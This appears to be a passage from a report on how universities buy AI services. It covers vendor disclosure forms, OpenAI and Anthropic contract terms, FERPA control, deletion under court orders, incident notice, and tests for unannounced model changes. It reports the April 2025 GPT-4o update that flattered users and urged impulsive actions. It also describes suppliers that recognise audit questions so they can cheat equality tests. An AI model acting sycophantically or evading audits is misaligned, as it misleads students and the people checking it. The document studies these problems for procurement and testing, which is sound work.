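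Vendors also worried that competitors would see their answers. Public-records laws let anyone request government documents, and one vendor warned that whatever a company wrote "could get right into your competitor's hands". Another would not disclose its methods because "that's our edge". This objection is reasonable for a system prompt or a method for adapting a model, but much weaker for an error rate, which would tell a competitor very little about how the product works. Vendors with poor results also have an obvious motive to raise it.

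Other vendors didn't have the information because they had built their products on another company's model, and that company had not told them what data it used for training. Some participants suggested that the coalition let vendors pick a common model from a list, because "everyone is using GPT". A list would save time, but vendors would still know nothing about the training data. They can test their own finished products, though, so relying on a model provider doesn't excuse the missing performance results.

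### Questionnaires as the start of a conversation

The researchers think governments should keep the FactSheet but use it to start a conversation with the vendor. When asked about the conditions in which its product performs poorly, one vendor replied that outcomes "totally depend on the use case". This is nearly useless as a disclosure, but a city can describe what it wants to do and ask again. Another vendor wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process". A city could ask who the reviewers are and what they look for.

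Vendors may also answer more frankly when they trust the buyer. A privacy specialist in one city recalled a vendor that did its best to answer because it felt safe in the relationship and knew the questions weren't a "gotcha". Its answer was imperfect, but it gave the two sides something to work on.

This argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers interviewed people and scored documents, but did not follow purchases to see whether vendors disclosed more as talks went on. They also volunteered in the coalition and worked with its leaders, which may have made them more likely to find some use for its form. But vendors that join such a coalition are probably more open than most, which makes the missing results more striking.

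A university with several hundred products can't talk to every vendor at length, so it would have to choose the products that handle sensitive records or give students advice. The researchers warn against certifying products on FactSheets alone and recommend adding independent audits, trials and an exchange of experience between governments.

### Would universities get better answers?

Vendors that sell to universities also build products on other companies' models, so they probably have the same gap in what they know. They should worry less about competitors, because they send the HECVAT to a customer, not to a public registry, and can ask for a confidentiality agreement first. But public universities are subject to state public-records laws, so some vendors may still be cautious.

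The scores don't transfer so easily to universities. Many of the FactSheets described products for city work, such as software that reviews building permits, and vendors answered in their own words. The HECVAT consists largely of yes-or-no questions, and it's hard to fault a vendor for omitting an error rate that nobody requested. Purdue's form is closer to the FactSheet, although its sample answers should make it harder for a vendor to claim it didn't know what the university wanted. Researchers would have trouble repeating the count for universities, because EDUCAUSE doesn't collect completed HECVATs.

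A university that asks for performance figures should therefore expect some vendors to have none, and decide beforehand how to handle those vendors. It could make its AI review a condition of purchase, as one city in the earlier interviews did.

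## What AI contracts promise about data and about behaviour

A vendor that gives no error rate on a questionnaire could still promise one in its contract, but its own supplier makes no such promise. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, both publish standard terms for businesses that use their models. In these terms, the companies make firm commitments about customers' data, in language that a university lawyer would recognise from older software contracts, but they leave customers to check the models' answers.

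Some universities deal with these companies directly. Smith (2026), in *Universities Need AI Infrastructure. They Don't Need AI Lock-In*, reports that UNSW Sydney has announced ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's product for universities, for more than 80,000 students and staff. A university that buys an advising assistant from a small vendor is in a weaker position, because the vendor is the model provider's customer and the university has only the promises that the vendor makes or passes on.

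### Two providers' terms side by side

OpenAI replaced its May 2025 services agreement with a new version in January 2026. ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' terms, shows that the new version kept the main clauses on liability, deletion and reductions in service. OpenAI (2025) also updated its data processing addendum, effective the same date. Anthropic's equivalent documents are its *Commercial Terms of Service* and *Data Processing Addendum* (2025).

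| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Will not use customers' content to improve its services unless they agree | "May not train models" on customers' content |
| Retention during the contract | Makes the customer responsible for choosing retention settings | May store data for the length of the contract, but destroys it sooner on request |
| New subprocessors | Customer has 30 days to object, and either side may leave if they cannot agree | Customer has 15 days to object, and the two sides then look for a solution |
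| Audit by the customer | Once a year at the customer's expense, where data protection law requires it | Normally once a year at the customer's expense, on agreed terms |
| Deletion at the end | Within 30 days, except for data it must keep by law and content that broke its rules | Within 30 days, except for legal duties, disputes and combating harmful use |
| Security | Follows a published list of measures | Follows a list of measures attached to the addendum |
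| Accuracy | No warranty | No warranty, and the customer must warn its users |
| Changes to the service | Emails the customer if an update "materially reduces" what the service can do | No clause on this in the main terms |
| Notice of a breach | "Without undue delay" | Within 48 hours |
| Limit on liability | Twelve months' fees, with a few exceptions | Twelve months' fees, except for the claims each side agrees to cover |

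Most of the rows about data would also fit a contract for payroll software. Anthropic's security list requires staff passwords of at least 16 characters and a second login check for all access to systems that process customers' data. PowerSchool also promised secure logins, but its support portal had neither safeguard, so a university still needs an outside assessor's evidence that Anthropic follows its list.

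The two audit clauses could give customers quite different rights, although they look alike. Anthropic will let a customer audit its compliance with the addendum if the two sides agree on the details. OpenAI allows an audit only "to the extent required by Data Protection Laws", and it may supply a summary of its audit reports instead where those laws permit. European law gives customers a right to audit companies that process personal data for them. A US university would need a similar right under a law that applies to it, and the federal conditions for contractors that hold student records don't mention audits.

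The clauses on subprocessors work as they would for any online service, but the provider sends notices of changes to its own customer. If a small vendor built the product on the provider's service, the vendor receives the notice and has 15 or 30 days to object. The university may hear of the change after the deadline, or not at all. Its contract with the vendor should require the vendor to forward these notices within a few days.

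Both addenda also describe the personal data the parties expect the customer to send. Anthropic's entry for special categories, the European legal term for data on subjects such as health and religion, is "None". OpenAI's states that nobody intends to transfer sensitive data, though users may include some unexpectedly. But students will tell an advising assistant about depression, pregnancy and disability. A university should correct this entry before signing, since an inaccurate description could complicate a later dispute over which safeguards were appropriate.

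The deletion clauses let both companies keep some content that they connect with misuse, an exception that older software contracts would rarely need. This is a reasonable way to catch people who abuse the service, but an automatic filter can also flag a student who is writing about violence for a criminology essay or describing an assault. The provider may therefore keep some of the most sensitive conversations longest. The university should ask who can read flagged content and when the provider deletes it.

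Two companies are a small sample. ConductAtlas advertises an analysis of 872 provisions on eight AI platforms, but a count of provisions doesn't show how many providers disclaim accuracy or what customers get by negotiating. ConductAtlas also used software to write its summary of OpenAI's agreement, and states that no person read the summary.

### Who is responsible for the answers

Anthropic makes customers responsible for deciding whether outputs suit their purpose and where a person should review them. Customers must also tell their users not to rely on factual statements in outputs without checking them, because the statements "may be false, incomplete, misleading" or out of date. OpenAI makes the customer "solely responsible" for evaluating accuracy. It warrants that the service will match its documentation in all important respects, but a customer could hardly use that warranty to complain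 about a missed prerequisite unless the documentation promised the model would catch it.

There is a good case for this position. A model provider doesn't know whether a customer will use its model to draft poems or to advise on degree requirements, and it can't see whether the customer's course catalogue is correct. If it promised how the model would behave, it would have to set its prices for the riskiest use. The argument is much weaker for a vendor that sells an advising assistant. That vendor knows the purpose, writes the instructions and chooses the model, so it is the right one to ask for an error rate.

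If a vendor copies its supplier's disclaimer into its own contract, only the university is responsible for the answers. If the vendor promises accuracy, it bears the risk alone because it can't recover the cost from the supplier.

The terms on legal claims by outsiders also favour the vendor when an answer is wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic will both defend a customer against certain claims that the service or its outputs infringe copyright or other intellectual property. Neither offers to defend a university against a student who lost a year by following bad advice. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs if an outsider sues over "Customer Content", which includes the model's outputs. If a student sued both the university and OpenAI over a wrong answer, the university could therefore have to pay OpenAI's costs as well as its own. Anthropic requires customers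 to cover less, mainly claims about the data they put in and about uses that break its rules.

A contract's limit on liability can be far smaller than the losses a breach could cause. If a university pays $50,000 a year for a service that holds the records of 25,000 students, a limit of twelve months' fees comes to $2 per student. In the earlier interviews, one university's security chief estimated that losing all its health records could bring a fine of about $50 million, a thousand times the $50,000 limit. OpenAI allows claims for indirect losses if it breaches its security or confidentiality duties, but the overall limit normally still applies unless OpenAI was grossly negligent or acted deliberately.

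A limit this low can also undermine an insurance requirement. The University of California expects suppliers to carry at least $1 million of cover, but an insurer generally pays only what its client legally owes. A vendor with $5 million of insurance and a $50,000 limit on liability may owe the university only $50,000, so a reviewer should check the insurance and liability clauses together.

Anthropic's separate terms for schools repeat the accuracy disclaimer in its commercial terms, including the duty to warn users, and so do its terms for US government buyers. This suggests that the companies regard the allocation of responsibility for outputs as fixed, though a large customer may have privately negotiated better terms.

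Customers take on more responsibility when software can act as well as answer. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, cover ChatGPT Edu and the company's other products, including AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks such as sending messages or making purchases. The terms make the customer responsible for whatever an agent does on its behalf and for supervising it in a way that suits the task. The customer also uses third-party apps at its own risk, and OpenAI disclaims responsibility for data once it reaches someone else's app.

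These terms also override the main agreement where the two conflict, so a university could negotiate a better clause in the agreement and then lose its benefit to standard terms that its lawyers had not read. In OpenAI's agreement for US government buyers, the order form takes precedence over both documents. If a university's agreement has the same order of precedence, the order form is the safest place for any terms it has negotiated.

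### A change that the customer can only accept or leave

The clause on changes to the service shows how a term written for ordinary software can fail to cover important changes in an AI service. If an update materially reduces what the service can do, OpenAI notifies the customer, who then has five business days to decide whether to leave, with 30 days' notice. This makes sense when a supplier removes a feature, such as spreadsheet export. But a new model may keep every feature and score higher on most tests, yet give worse advice about one university's degree rules. The university would probably struggle to prove that this "materially reduces" the service.

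Five business days is also very little time for a university to notice the problem, test enough answers to be sure, and find a replacement. Smith describes how staff build their own assistants on a platform and connect other university systems to it, so changing supplier means undoing years of work. The right to leave therefore becomes much less useful over time. Smith recommends that universities keep the rules on identity, data access and security in a layer they control, and run different companies' models underneath it. UNSW is developing an environment with several models alongside its OpenAI deployment.

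OpenAI may remove a customised version of ChatGPT, which it calls a GPT, at any time, for any reason and without notice. An advising office that has built its assistant this way could lose it on the first day of registration. Anthropic's main terms have no clause on reductions in service, but they let a customer end the contract at any time and normally require Anthropic to give 30 days' notice before ending it. The contracts do not show how often the models behind approved products actually change or how much warning customers get, so these have to be measured.

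### What "direct control" would mean for an AI service

US universities must also meet a legal condition, whatever a supplier offers. FERPA's exception for contractors requires the university to keep them under its "direct control". The U.S. Department of Education's *Who is a “school official” under FERPA?* specifies that this means control "with respect to the use and maintenance of education records". The contractor must also use the records only for the purpose the university disclosed them for, obey the limits on passing them on, and fit the description of a school official in the university's annual notice to students.

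The regulation, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), also requires control over the use and maintenance of records. So the university has to control which records the service receives, what the service does with them and how long it keeps them, but probably not how a model phrases a paragraph.

A contract can give a university much of the direct control it needs over a vendor's use of student records. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Who Exactly IS a "School Official" Anyway?* interprets the US Department of Education's 2008 rulemaking as requiring contracts that limit vendors to appropriate educational uses. The trade publication VKTR argues that a vendor's promises of "no training" or "short retention" are not enough, because the university must still demonstrate control. These positions are compatible, since a promise not to train rules out only one use of the records, while direct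 control implies that the university decides on every use.

Both providers come fairly close to this in their data terms. Each promises to process personal data only on the customer's instructions, unless a law requires otherwise. OpenAI counts the settings a customer chooses in its products as instructions, so an administrator's choices have legal weight. A university that never looks at the retention setting may, under the contract, have instructed OpenAI to keep student conversations longer than it intended.

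Control over data is harder to show when a vendor passes the data to another company. A university official asked *Ask the FERPA Professor*, an advice column from AACRAO, the American association of registrars and admissions officers, about a vendor that was passing records to a second company. The second company had replied that the existing disclosure to students covered it too, and the official worried that a contractor could keep adding others without the university knowing. The column's answer began with the university's duty to exercise direct control over outsourced records. In an AI product, the second company is often the model provider, which takes its instructions from the vendor.

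A cautious university would therefore want an AI vendor to accept its instructions about student records and to bind the provider to them. It would also want to decide which records the software can fetch and which connected tools can receive them, and to have a working way to retrieve and delete the records. This is an inference from the wording, and the department could read it more strictly or more loosely. Langevine (2026), in *Strengthening Federal Requirements for AI-Related Student Data Privacy and Governance*, was still urging the department in January to issue binding guidance on AI and student data.

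OpenAI's *Teacher Access Terms* (2026), which cover a version of ChatGPT for school and university teachers, are an agreement between OpenAI and the individual teacher. A university that isn't a party to the contract would struggle to claim direct control over records that a lecturer uploads under it.

A contract can also close a gap in FERPA. Clarke (2026) points out that once a vendor removes a set of direct identifiers, the data no longer counts as education records under the law, and the vendor can use it fairly freely. Researchers have repeatedly identified people in such data. A university that objects to training on its data should therefore make sure its ban covers de-identified copies as well as the originals.

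Students can do little about any of this themselves. They cannot sue a school under FERPA, and enforcement falls mainly to an office in the Department of Education (Congressional Research Service, 2026). They usually have no rights under the supplier's contract either. OpenAI's agreement for government buyers, for example, gives outsiders no right to bring a claim.

### When a court overrides a deletion promise

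A supplier can promise in good faith to delete data and later be unable to do so. In May 2025, in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted. These included chats that users had deleted, which OpenAI had told them it would erase.

The order covered the consumer versions of ChatGPT, the Team version for small organisations, and ordinary use of the API, the connection through which other companies' software sends text to OpenAI's models. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu, or API customers whose agreements said OpenAI would store none of their data. OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep some of the data it had already preserved.

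The order would therefore not have affected a university using ChatGPT Edu, but it might have affected one that bought an advising assistant from a small vendor. If that vendor used the ordinary API, OpenAI would have kept the students' questions. The university had probably never dealt with OpenAI and would not have known to ask about this.

The order didn't necessarily put OpenAI in breach of contract, because the company's deletion clause, like Anthropic's, has an exception for data that the law requires it to keep. Contracts for email and payroll systems have the same exception, and courts have long told companies to preserve evidence. AI services differ mainly in what the logs contain, since people type things into a chatbot that they wouldn't enter in a payroll form.

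The best protection is for the provider to store less. According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI deletes API data after 30 days by default, and customers with a qualifying use can ask it to retain nothing. A university can require its vendor to obtain a no-retention agreement and show it during the review. The provider would then have no logs for investigating a complaint, so the vendor or the university would have to keep its own, and a court could order them to preserve those too.

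### What public buyers have added

The US government has more bargaining power than any university, and its agreement with OpenAI shows what it obtained. The General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of federal agencies, approved the text on 30 April 2026. It differs from the ordinary agreement in several ways that a university would like:

- No material reduction in the service takes effect without the government's express consent.
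- Material changes to the agreement need both sides' signatures.
- OpenAI explicitly promises not to train models on the government's content, except for work done solely for the government's benefit.
- If OpenAI discontinues a service, it refunds the unused part of the fee.
- The government does not have to go to arbitration or cover OpenAI's legal costs.

The consent clause protects customers better than five business days to leave. But like the ordinary clause, it applies only to a material reduction in the service, so OpenAI could argue that it doesn't need consent to swap in a newer model.

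The government won no concessions on accuracy. It remains solely responsible for evaluating outputs, and OpenAI still does not guarantee that they will be accurate. The government also warrants that its content, which includes the outputs, will not lead third parties to bring claims against OpenAI. This warranty, which replaces the clause on covering OpenAI's costs, is odd because OpenAI's own model writes the outputs.

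OpenAI's customers take on further duties when they use services approved under FedRAMP, the federal security programme for online products. An agency that builds a chatbot through the API must restrict the chatbot's answers to certain topics or base them on trusted documents. It must also screen for abuse and have a person review any code the model writes before using it. These are sensible controls on behaviour that a university could adopt for its own assistant, but OpenAI makes them the buyer's responsibility.

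The government got some of its changes through procurement law rather than bargaining. According to the addendum, some of OpenAI's usual terms conflict with that law. Public universities may be able to make the same argument where state law forbids them to accept arbitration or pay another party's legal costs. Procurement law doesn't appear to have forced OpenAI to promise correct answers.

Public buyers have also drafted their own clauses. In March 2025, a network of public buyers supported by the European Commission updated the EU's voluntary model clauses for buying AI. The full version is for systems that EU law classes as high-risk, and a lighter one is for the rest. The full version commits the supplier to an appropriate level of accuracy, with the details in an annex. The parties still have to agree on the level and how to test it, and the clauses leave matters such as liability to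 the main contract.

In the United States, White House budget office memorandum M-25-22, issued in April 2025, sets rules for how federal agencies buy AI. It applies to purchases that started in or after about October 2025. Contracts must bar suppliers from using non-public government data to train commercially available models without the agency's consent. Universities don't have to follow the memorandum when they buy for themselves, but they can borrow its terms.

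Education ministers have so far made less specific requests. According to Smith, they called for AI systems that outsiders can audit and data that schools can take elsewhere at a UNESCO meeting in Paris in September 2026. A university would still have to turn those aims into contract clauses and persuade a supplier to agree to them.

### Notice of harm without an intruder

Universities rely on suppliers to tell them when something goes wrong, but the breach clauses in AI contracts cover a rather narrow set of events. Anthropic must give notice of a breach of its own security that leads to the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data. OpenAI uses a similar definition that also covers its subprocessors. Both definitions include accidents, so an engineer who left a database open to the public would trigger either clause.

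Suppose an advising assistant shows one student another student's disability arrangements. If the vendor's software fetched the wrong record because of a faulty access check, the vendor's security failed and the provider's probably did not. If the assistant was allowed to read both records and the model mixed them up, every safeguard may have worked as designed. The vendor could then argue that no security breach occurred, and the university could reply that showing a record to the wrong person is itself a security failure. This dispute could outlast the deadline for telling the student.

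Other kinds of harm fall clearly outside the definition. An assistant exposes no personal data when it gives hundreds of students the wrong withdrawal date or responds badly to a student in crisis. Under these clauses, a provider could learn of such a fault from another customer and correct it without having to notify the university.

Suppliers have begun to disclose some of these problems voluntarily. *U.S. AI Task Force Discusses Vendor Incident Reporting* (Campus Technology, 2026) describes a framework that OpenAI published on 16 September for reporting misalignment, or model behaviour that departs from what its developers intended. The framework covers unauthorised actions and failures that cast doubt on the company's published safety claims. A case can qualify even if it did no harm and isn't part of a wider pattern.

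OpenAI's misalignment reports cover behaviour that a breach clause would miss, but OpenAI publishes them for everyone, so a university would have to work out whether a fault affects the product it uses. OpenAI also cautions that individual reports don't show how often misalignment occurs. A university can't treat a lack of reports as reassurance either, because OpenAI decides what qualifies.

At a meeting of a US presidential task force on AI on 12 November 2026, a Defense Department official described progress towards national reporting standards for AI developers. The task force also considered encouraging operators of critical infrastructure to disclose weaknesses and attacks without fear of legal consequences, but it announced no new requirements. According to Campus Technology, the account of the meeting does not specify who would have to report, what would trigger a report or how quickly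 it would be due.

A university can settle those questions in its own contract, at least with a vendor that wants the sale. Besides the usual breach clause, it could ask for notice when:

- the service shows personal data to someone with no right to see it, whatever the cause;
- the service takes an action through a connected system that nobody authorised;
- the vendor confirms a fault that could seriously mislead or harm users of the version the university has;
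- the vendor or provider restricts a feature because of how it behaved.

The threshold for notice matters because an AI service makes small mistakes every day, and reporting each one would bury the important cases. The deadline for notice should run from when the vendor learns of a problem at any of its customers, because the vendor often knows more than the university about problems elsewhere. In many other cases, a student or an adviser on campus will be the first to know of a problem, so the university also needs a place for them to report it and a contract that obliges the vendor to investigate.

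## Whether an approved AI service stays the same

Suppliers' release notes and fault reports give some idea of how often the service behind an approved product changes. Researchers have also developed tests that customers can run. Knowing the cause of a change helps, because a measure that prevents one kind of change often does not prevent another.

### Five causes of change

The provider can serve a new model under an old name. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and by 8 October it was sending every request for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A vendor whose software requested the older model would have kept receiving answers, with no error showing that they came from a different one. Google also offers names such as "gemini-flash-latest", which it switched to a new model in January 2026 and again in May. A vendor that uses such a name has accepted changes in advance, though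 the university may not know this.

A provider's assurances about a version can be short-lived. On 18 September, Google said it would keep serving its 2.5 models "until further notice". It gave that notice on 2 November, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements. From 1 December, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro went to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Google warned that the newer model handles tools differently, so some software could break.

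Other providers retire a model and refuse further requests for it. In *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, Make warned users of its automation software that any workflow still using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 after that date would fail.

The vendor can also rewrite its own instructions to the model, usually without leaving a public record.

New tools and documents can change what a service does even if the model stays the same. Google's Antigravity agent, which writes and runs code, gained tools for searching files in a version released on 17 September 2026, and the previous version shut down 18 days later. If an advising assistant gained a tool for looking up financial aid records, it could reveal information that no reviewer had considered. Sometimes the university makes the change itself, for example by uploading a new course catalogue.

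Finally, the software that runs the model can develop a fault. Nobody has decided to change anything, so the supplier has nothing to announce until someone finds the problem.

### The first measurements

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models then behind ChatGPT. In one test, they asked the models to reason step by step about whether numbers were prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

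*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* argues that the study showed a change in GPT-4's behaviour, not the loss of capability that many readers inferred. A model may keep an ability but stop displaying it in response to a particular prompt. The first version of the study had also tested only prime numbers. When the critics tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". Both versions seemed to be guessing, and the March version scored higher in the study because its usual guess was correct for primes.

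The current version of the study uses 500 primes and 500 composites, and accuracy still falls. A model that always answered "prime" would score 50% on those questions, so guessing doesn't explain the March model's 84%. The choice of numbers may account for some of the disagreement. The critics used composites with no small factors, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so many would have been even or ended in 5.

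The revised figures still support the critics' main point. Without the instruction to reason step by step, GPT-4's accuracy fell much less, from 59.6% to 51.0%, so most of the larger fall came from the June version not following that instruction. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. An engineer might have recovered the lost accuracy by rewording the prompt, but the critics accept that a change in behaviour can affect users in much the same way as a lost ability.

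### A GPT-4o update that passed its tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Late on Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, a regular user could have encountered the old model, the new one, the new one with different instructions, and the old one again.

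OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the other results. It had no release test for sycophancy, meaning excessive eagerness to please the user. A new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, probably contributed to the problem.

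The company did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, so a contract clause requiring notice of major changes probably would not have helped. A university that tested the assistant only on degree rules might have missed the problem too. It would also need to test whether the assistant simply agrees when a student proposes a bad plan, such as leaving university after one failed exam.

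OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release. These commitments are useful, but the company acknowledges that its tests won't catch everything.

### Faults behind an unchanged name

Anthropic's customers had trouble in August and September 2025 even though nobody had replaced the models they were using. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults in its serving software:

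- From 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected about 0.8% of requests at first, but 16% in the worst hour on 31 August, after a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting made some models occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. Anthropic reversed it on 2 September.
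- Also on 25 August, new code exposed a fault in the program that prepares Anthropic's software for Google's chips. The models sometimes dropped the most likely next word. Anthropic confirmed this for one model and suspected it in two others.

The rate of misrouting depended on where customers bought the service. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Two universities using the same named model could therefore have had different results, and a test that found no problems at one would have proved little about the other. A user's follow-up requests also tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people got many bad answers while most got none.

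Anthropic acknowledges that its evaluations missed the decline users were reporting, partly because the model often recovered well from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to study. A university reviewer would want this safeguard, but here it made a fault in the model's behaviour harder to find. Users helped by sending specific examples.

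A university would have struggled to detect the first fault in its early weeks. If the fault affected 0.8% of requests, it would have misrouted about four questions in a 500-question test, and not all of those answers would have been wrong.

### Testing whether a service still uses the same model

A customer who suspects a change can compare the service's answers with answers from a reference model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set out a statistical method for doing this. Their test works as follows:

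1. The customer chooses some prompts, say 25, and collects about ten answers to each from the service.
2. The customer collects the same number from a reference, which can be a trusted copy of the model or the same service at an earlier date.
3. A program compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same character.
4. It then calculates how far apart the two sets are:

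distance = average match within the reference set + average match within the service's set − 2 × average match between the sets

If both sets came from the same model, each answer should be about as similar to the other set as to its own, and the distance should be close to zero. To find out how large a distance could arise by chance, the program repeatedly shuffles the answers between the sets and recalculates the distance. The test reports a difference if the original distance is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones.

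Gao and colleagues tried this on models they had deliberately altered, for example by storing a model's numbers less precisely to save computing costs. With ten answers per prompt and a 5% false alarm rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%. It also detected a small amount of extra training more than half the time, even when the training used computer code and the prompts came from Wikipedia. This suggests that an update meant for programmers could change the answers other users get.

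They then tested 31 commercial services from nine companies, all offering one of four Llama models from Meta, whose files anyone can download. In summer 2024, 11 of the 31 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the published models. Each test cost less than a dollar. Only two of the companies had disclosed changes that could alter the answers. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of three companies whose services passed every test, and the paper discloses this connection.

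A detected difference is best treated as a reason to grade some of the service's answers, but it doesn't mean the service has become worse. On a coding task, the measured distance was only moderately related to the difference in accuracy.

The method also needs a good reference, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the files for their main models. A university could save the product's answers on the day it approves the product and compare later answers with them. That would detect later changes, but would not show whether the vendor was using the promised model on the day of approval. A difference in the answers could also come from an edited instruction or a new catalogue rather than a different model.

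### Later tests and ways around them

Some of the 11 differences may have had innocent explanations. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that honest providers can run the same model in many legitimate ways. Gao and colleagues accepted only two versions of each model as references. The newer method allows for more variation, and it met its target for false alarms on all 26 ordinary honest services. With a few hundred requests, it could still detect a supplier that substituted another model 10% of the time.

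Passing Gao and colleagues' test proves less than failing it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the test to three resellers of access to well-known models and finds that one reseller's "GPT-5" gave answers distinguishable from the official model's. The paper cautions that a pass applies only to the samples tested and does not certify the service.

A dishonest supplier could also try to cheat on the test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers suppliers that recognise test questions or randomly mix answers from the right model and a substitute. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) adds that unusual test questions are easier to recognise, so the supplier can send only those to the right model. A university can make its test harder to spot by using ordinary student questions and spreading them over several days.

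Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) describe a cheaper way to monitor a model in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They request a single token (roughly a word or part of one) and track the probabilities the model gives to possible tokens. This can detect one step of extra training at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. But an advising assistant shows students only its answers, so the vendor would have to run this test.

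*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a test that detects changes in a model using only its answers, but the tester must be able to set the temperature, which controls how random those answers are. Anthropic removed that setting from its October 2026 interface, and Google began phasing it out in July. Customers of the newest models may therefore need a modified test.

### Marking the same questions again

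To find out whether the advice has got worse, someone has to mark it. Suppose staff ask an assistant 500 questions before approval and find 20 errors, then ask the same questions six months later and find 35. The error rate has risen from 4% to 7%. A standard calculation compares this rise with the variation that chance would produce:

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(p(1 − p) × 2/n)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, p is the rate for both rounds combined, and n is the number of questions in each round. The z-score is about 2.1. If the service had not changed, a score further from zero than 1.96 would occur only about 5% of the time, so the rise is probably real.

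With only 100 questions, a rise from four errors to seven gives the same two rates but a z-score of about 0.9. An unchanged service would produce a difference at least that large about a third of the time, so the university could conclude very little. Even with 500 questions, the test would detect a rise in the true error rate from 4% to 7% only about 55% of the time. The university would need about 900 questions to detect it 80% of the time.

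The formula treats the two rounds as if they used different questions. When staff repeat the same ones, a paired test, known as McNemar's test, makes better use of the results. It ignores every question that had the same result both times and compares the number newly wrong, b, with the number newly right, c:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

In the 500-question example, b must exceed c by 15. If 15 answers became wrong and none became right, the z-score is 3.9, which is strong evidence of a decline. If all 20 old errors disappeared and 35 new ones replaced them, the z-score is only 2.0. Pairing therefore helps most when the service still handles most questions as it did before. It doesn't make the 100-question test reliable, because if three results change, all three will go the same way by chance a quarter of the time.

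Comparing answers question by question can also reveal changes that a total score doesn't show. Chen and colleagues did this in 2023 with a number puzzle. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 30.6% to 48.2%, but 77.2% of its final answers changed. If an advising assistant changed that much, many students would get different advice than friends who had asked a month earlier, regardless of its average accuracy.

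Since answers vary by chance, staff should run the whole set of test questions twice at the start to see how much the results differ when nothing has changed. They should also update the correct answers whenever the catalogue changes, and keep the questions secret from the vendor so that it can't tune the product to them. If they test every month and treat each z-score beyond 1.96 as an alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year could be as high as 46%, so they should repeat any test that raises an alarm before acting on it.

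Marking 500 answers at two minutes each takes about 17 hours. Software can mark answers to questions that have a definite answer, such as a deadline or a course code. A university could also have the vendor run a cheap weekly test for changes, and ask its advisers to mark answers only when the test signals a change or the supplier gives notice of one.

### What version pinning covers

Version pinning means keeping a product on one named model version instead of accepting updates automatically. It is the obvious remedy for unannounced updates, but it addresses only some of their causes.

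| Cause of change | Does pinning prevent it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| New model behind an old name | Yes, if the provider keeps the name fixed | A contract term requiring a fixed version |
| Retirement of a version | No, it only delays the move | Early notice and a test of the replacement |
| Edited vendor instructions | No | A record of edits, with a repeat test after important ones |
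| New tools or documents | No | University approval before the vendor adds a tool |
| Fault in the serving software | No | Regular tests and users' reports |

Microsoft, which resells other companies' models, lets customers move to each new default version, move only when the current version expires, or refuse automatic upgrades. In Microsoft's example of the first option, a service using the August 2024 version of GPT-4o switches automatically to the November version. Microsoft warns that if a customer refuses upgrades, the service stops working when its version is retired. A stoppage during registration would be embarrassing but obvious, whereas an automatic switch keeps the assistant running on a model that nobody at the university has tested.

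Pinned versions don't last long. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists seven Claude models retired between February and November 2026. Judging by the dates in their names, six lasted 12 to 16 months and one lasted 25. OpenAI will shut down the original GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, after 16 months, but the August 2024 version of GPT-4o will last 29 months, until January 2027. A university with a contract of three to five years should therefore expect to have to change versions at least twice.

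The notice customers get also varies. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models. OpenAI promises six months for generally available models and three for specialised ones, while previews may get only two weeks. It may shorten these periods if safety or legal concerns require it. OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 without explaining why they didn't get six. DigitalOcean, a hosting company, normally gives 14 days, although it may adjust this for models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

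Anthropic emails customers who use a retiring model through its own interface, but tells those on cloud platforms to check the dates themselves. A small vendor could miss the retirement date, or choose a replacement model without telling the university.

Two services from the same company can treat old versions differently. Google's developer service redirects many requests for old models to newer ones. Google Cloud, its service for businesses, warns of errors when models reach their retirement dates. It also offers model names that always point to the latest stable version. A reviewer should ask which model and which service the vendor uses.

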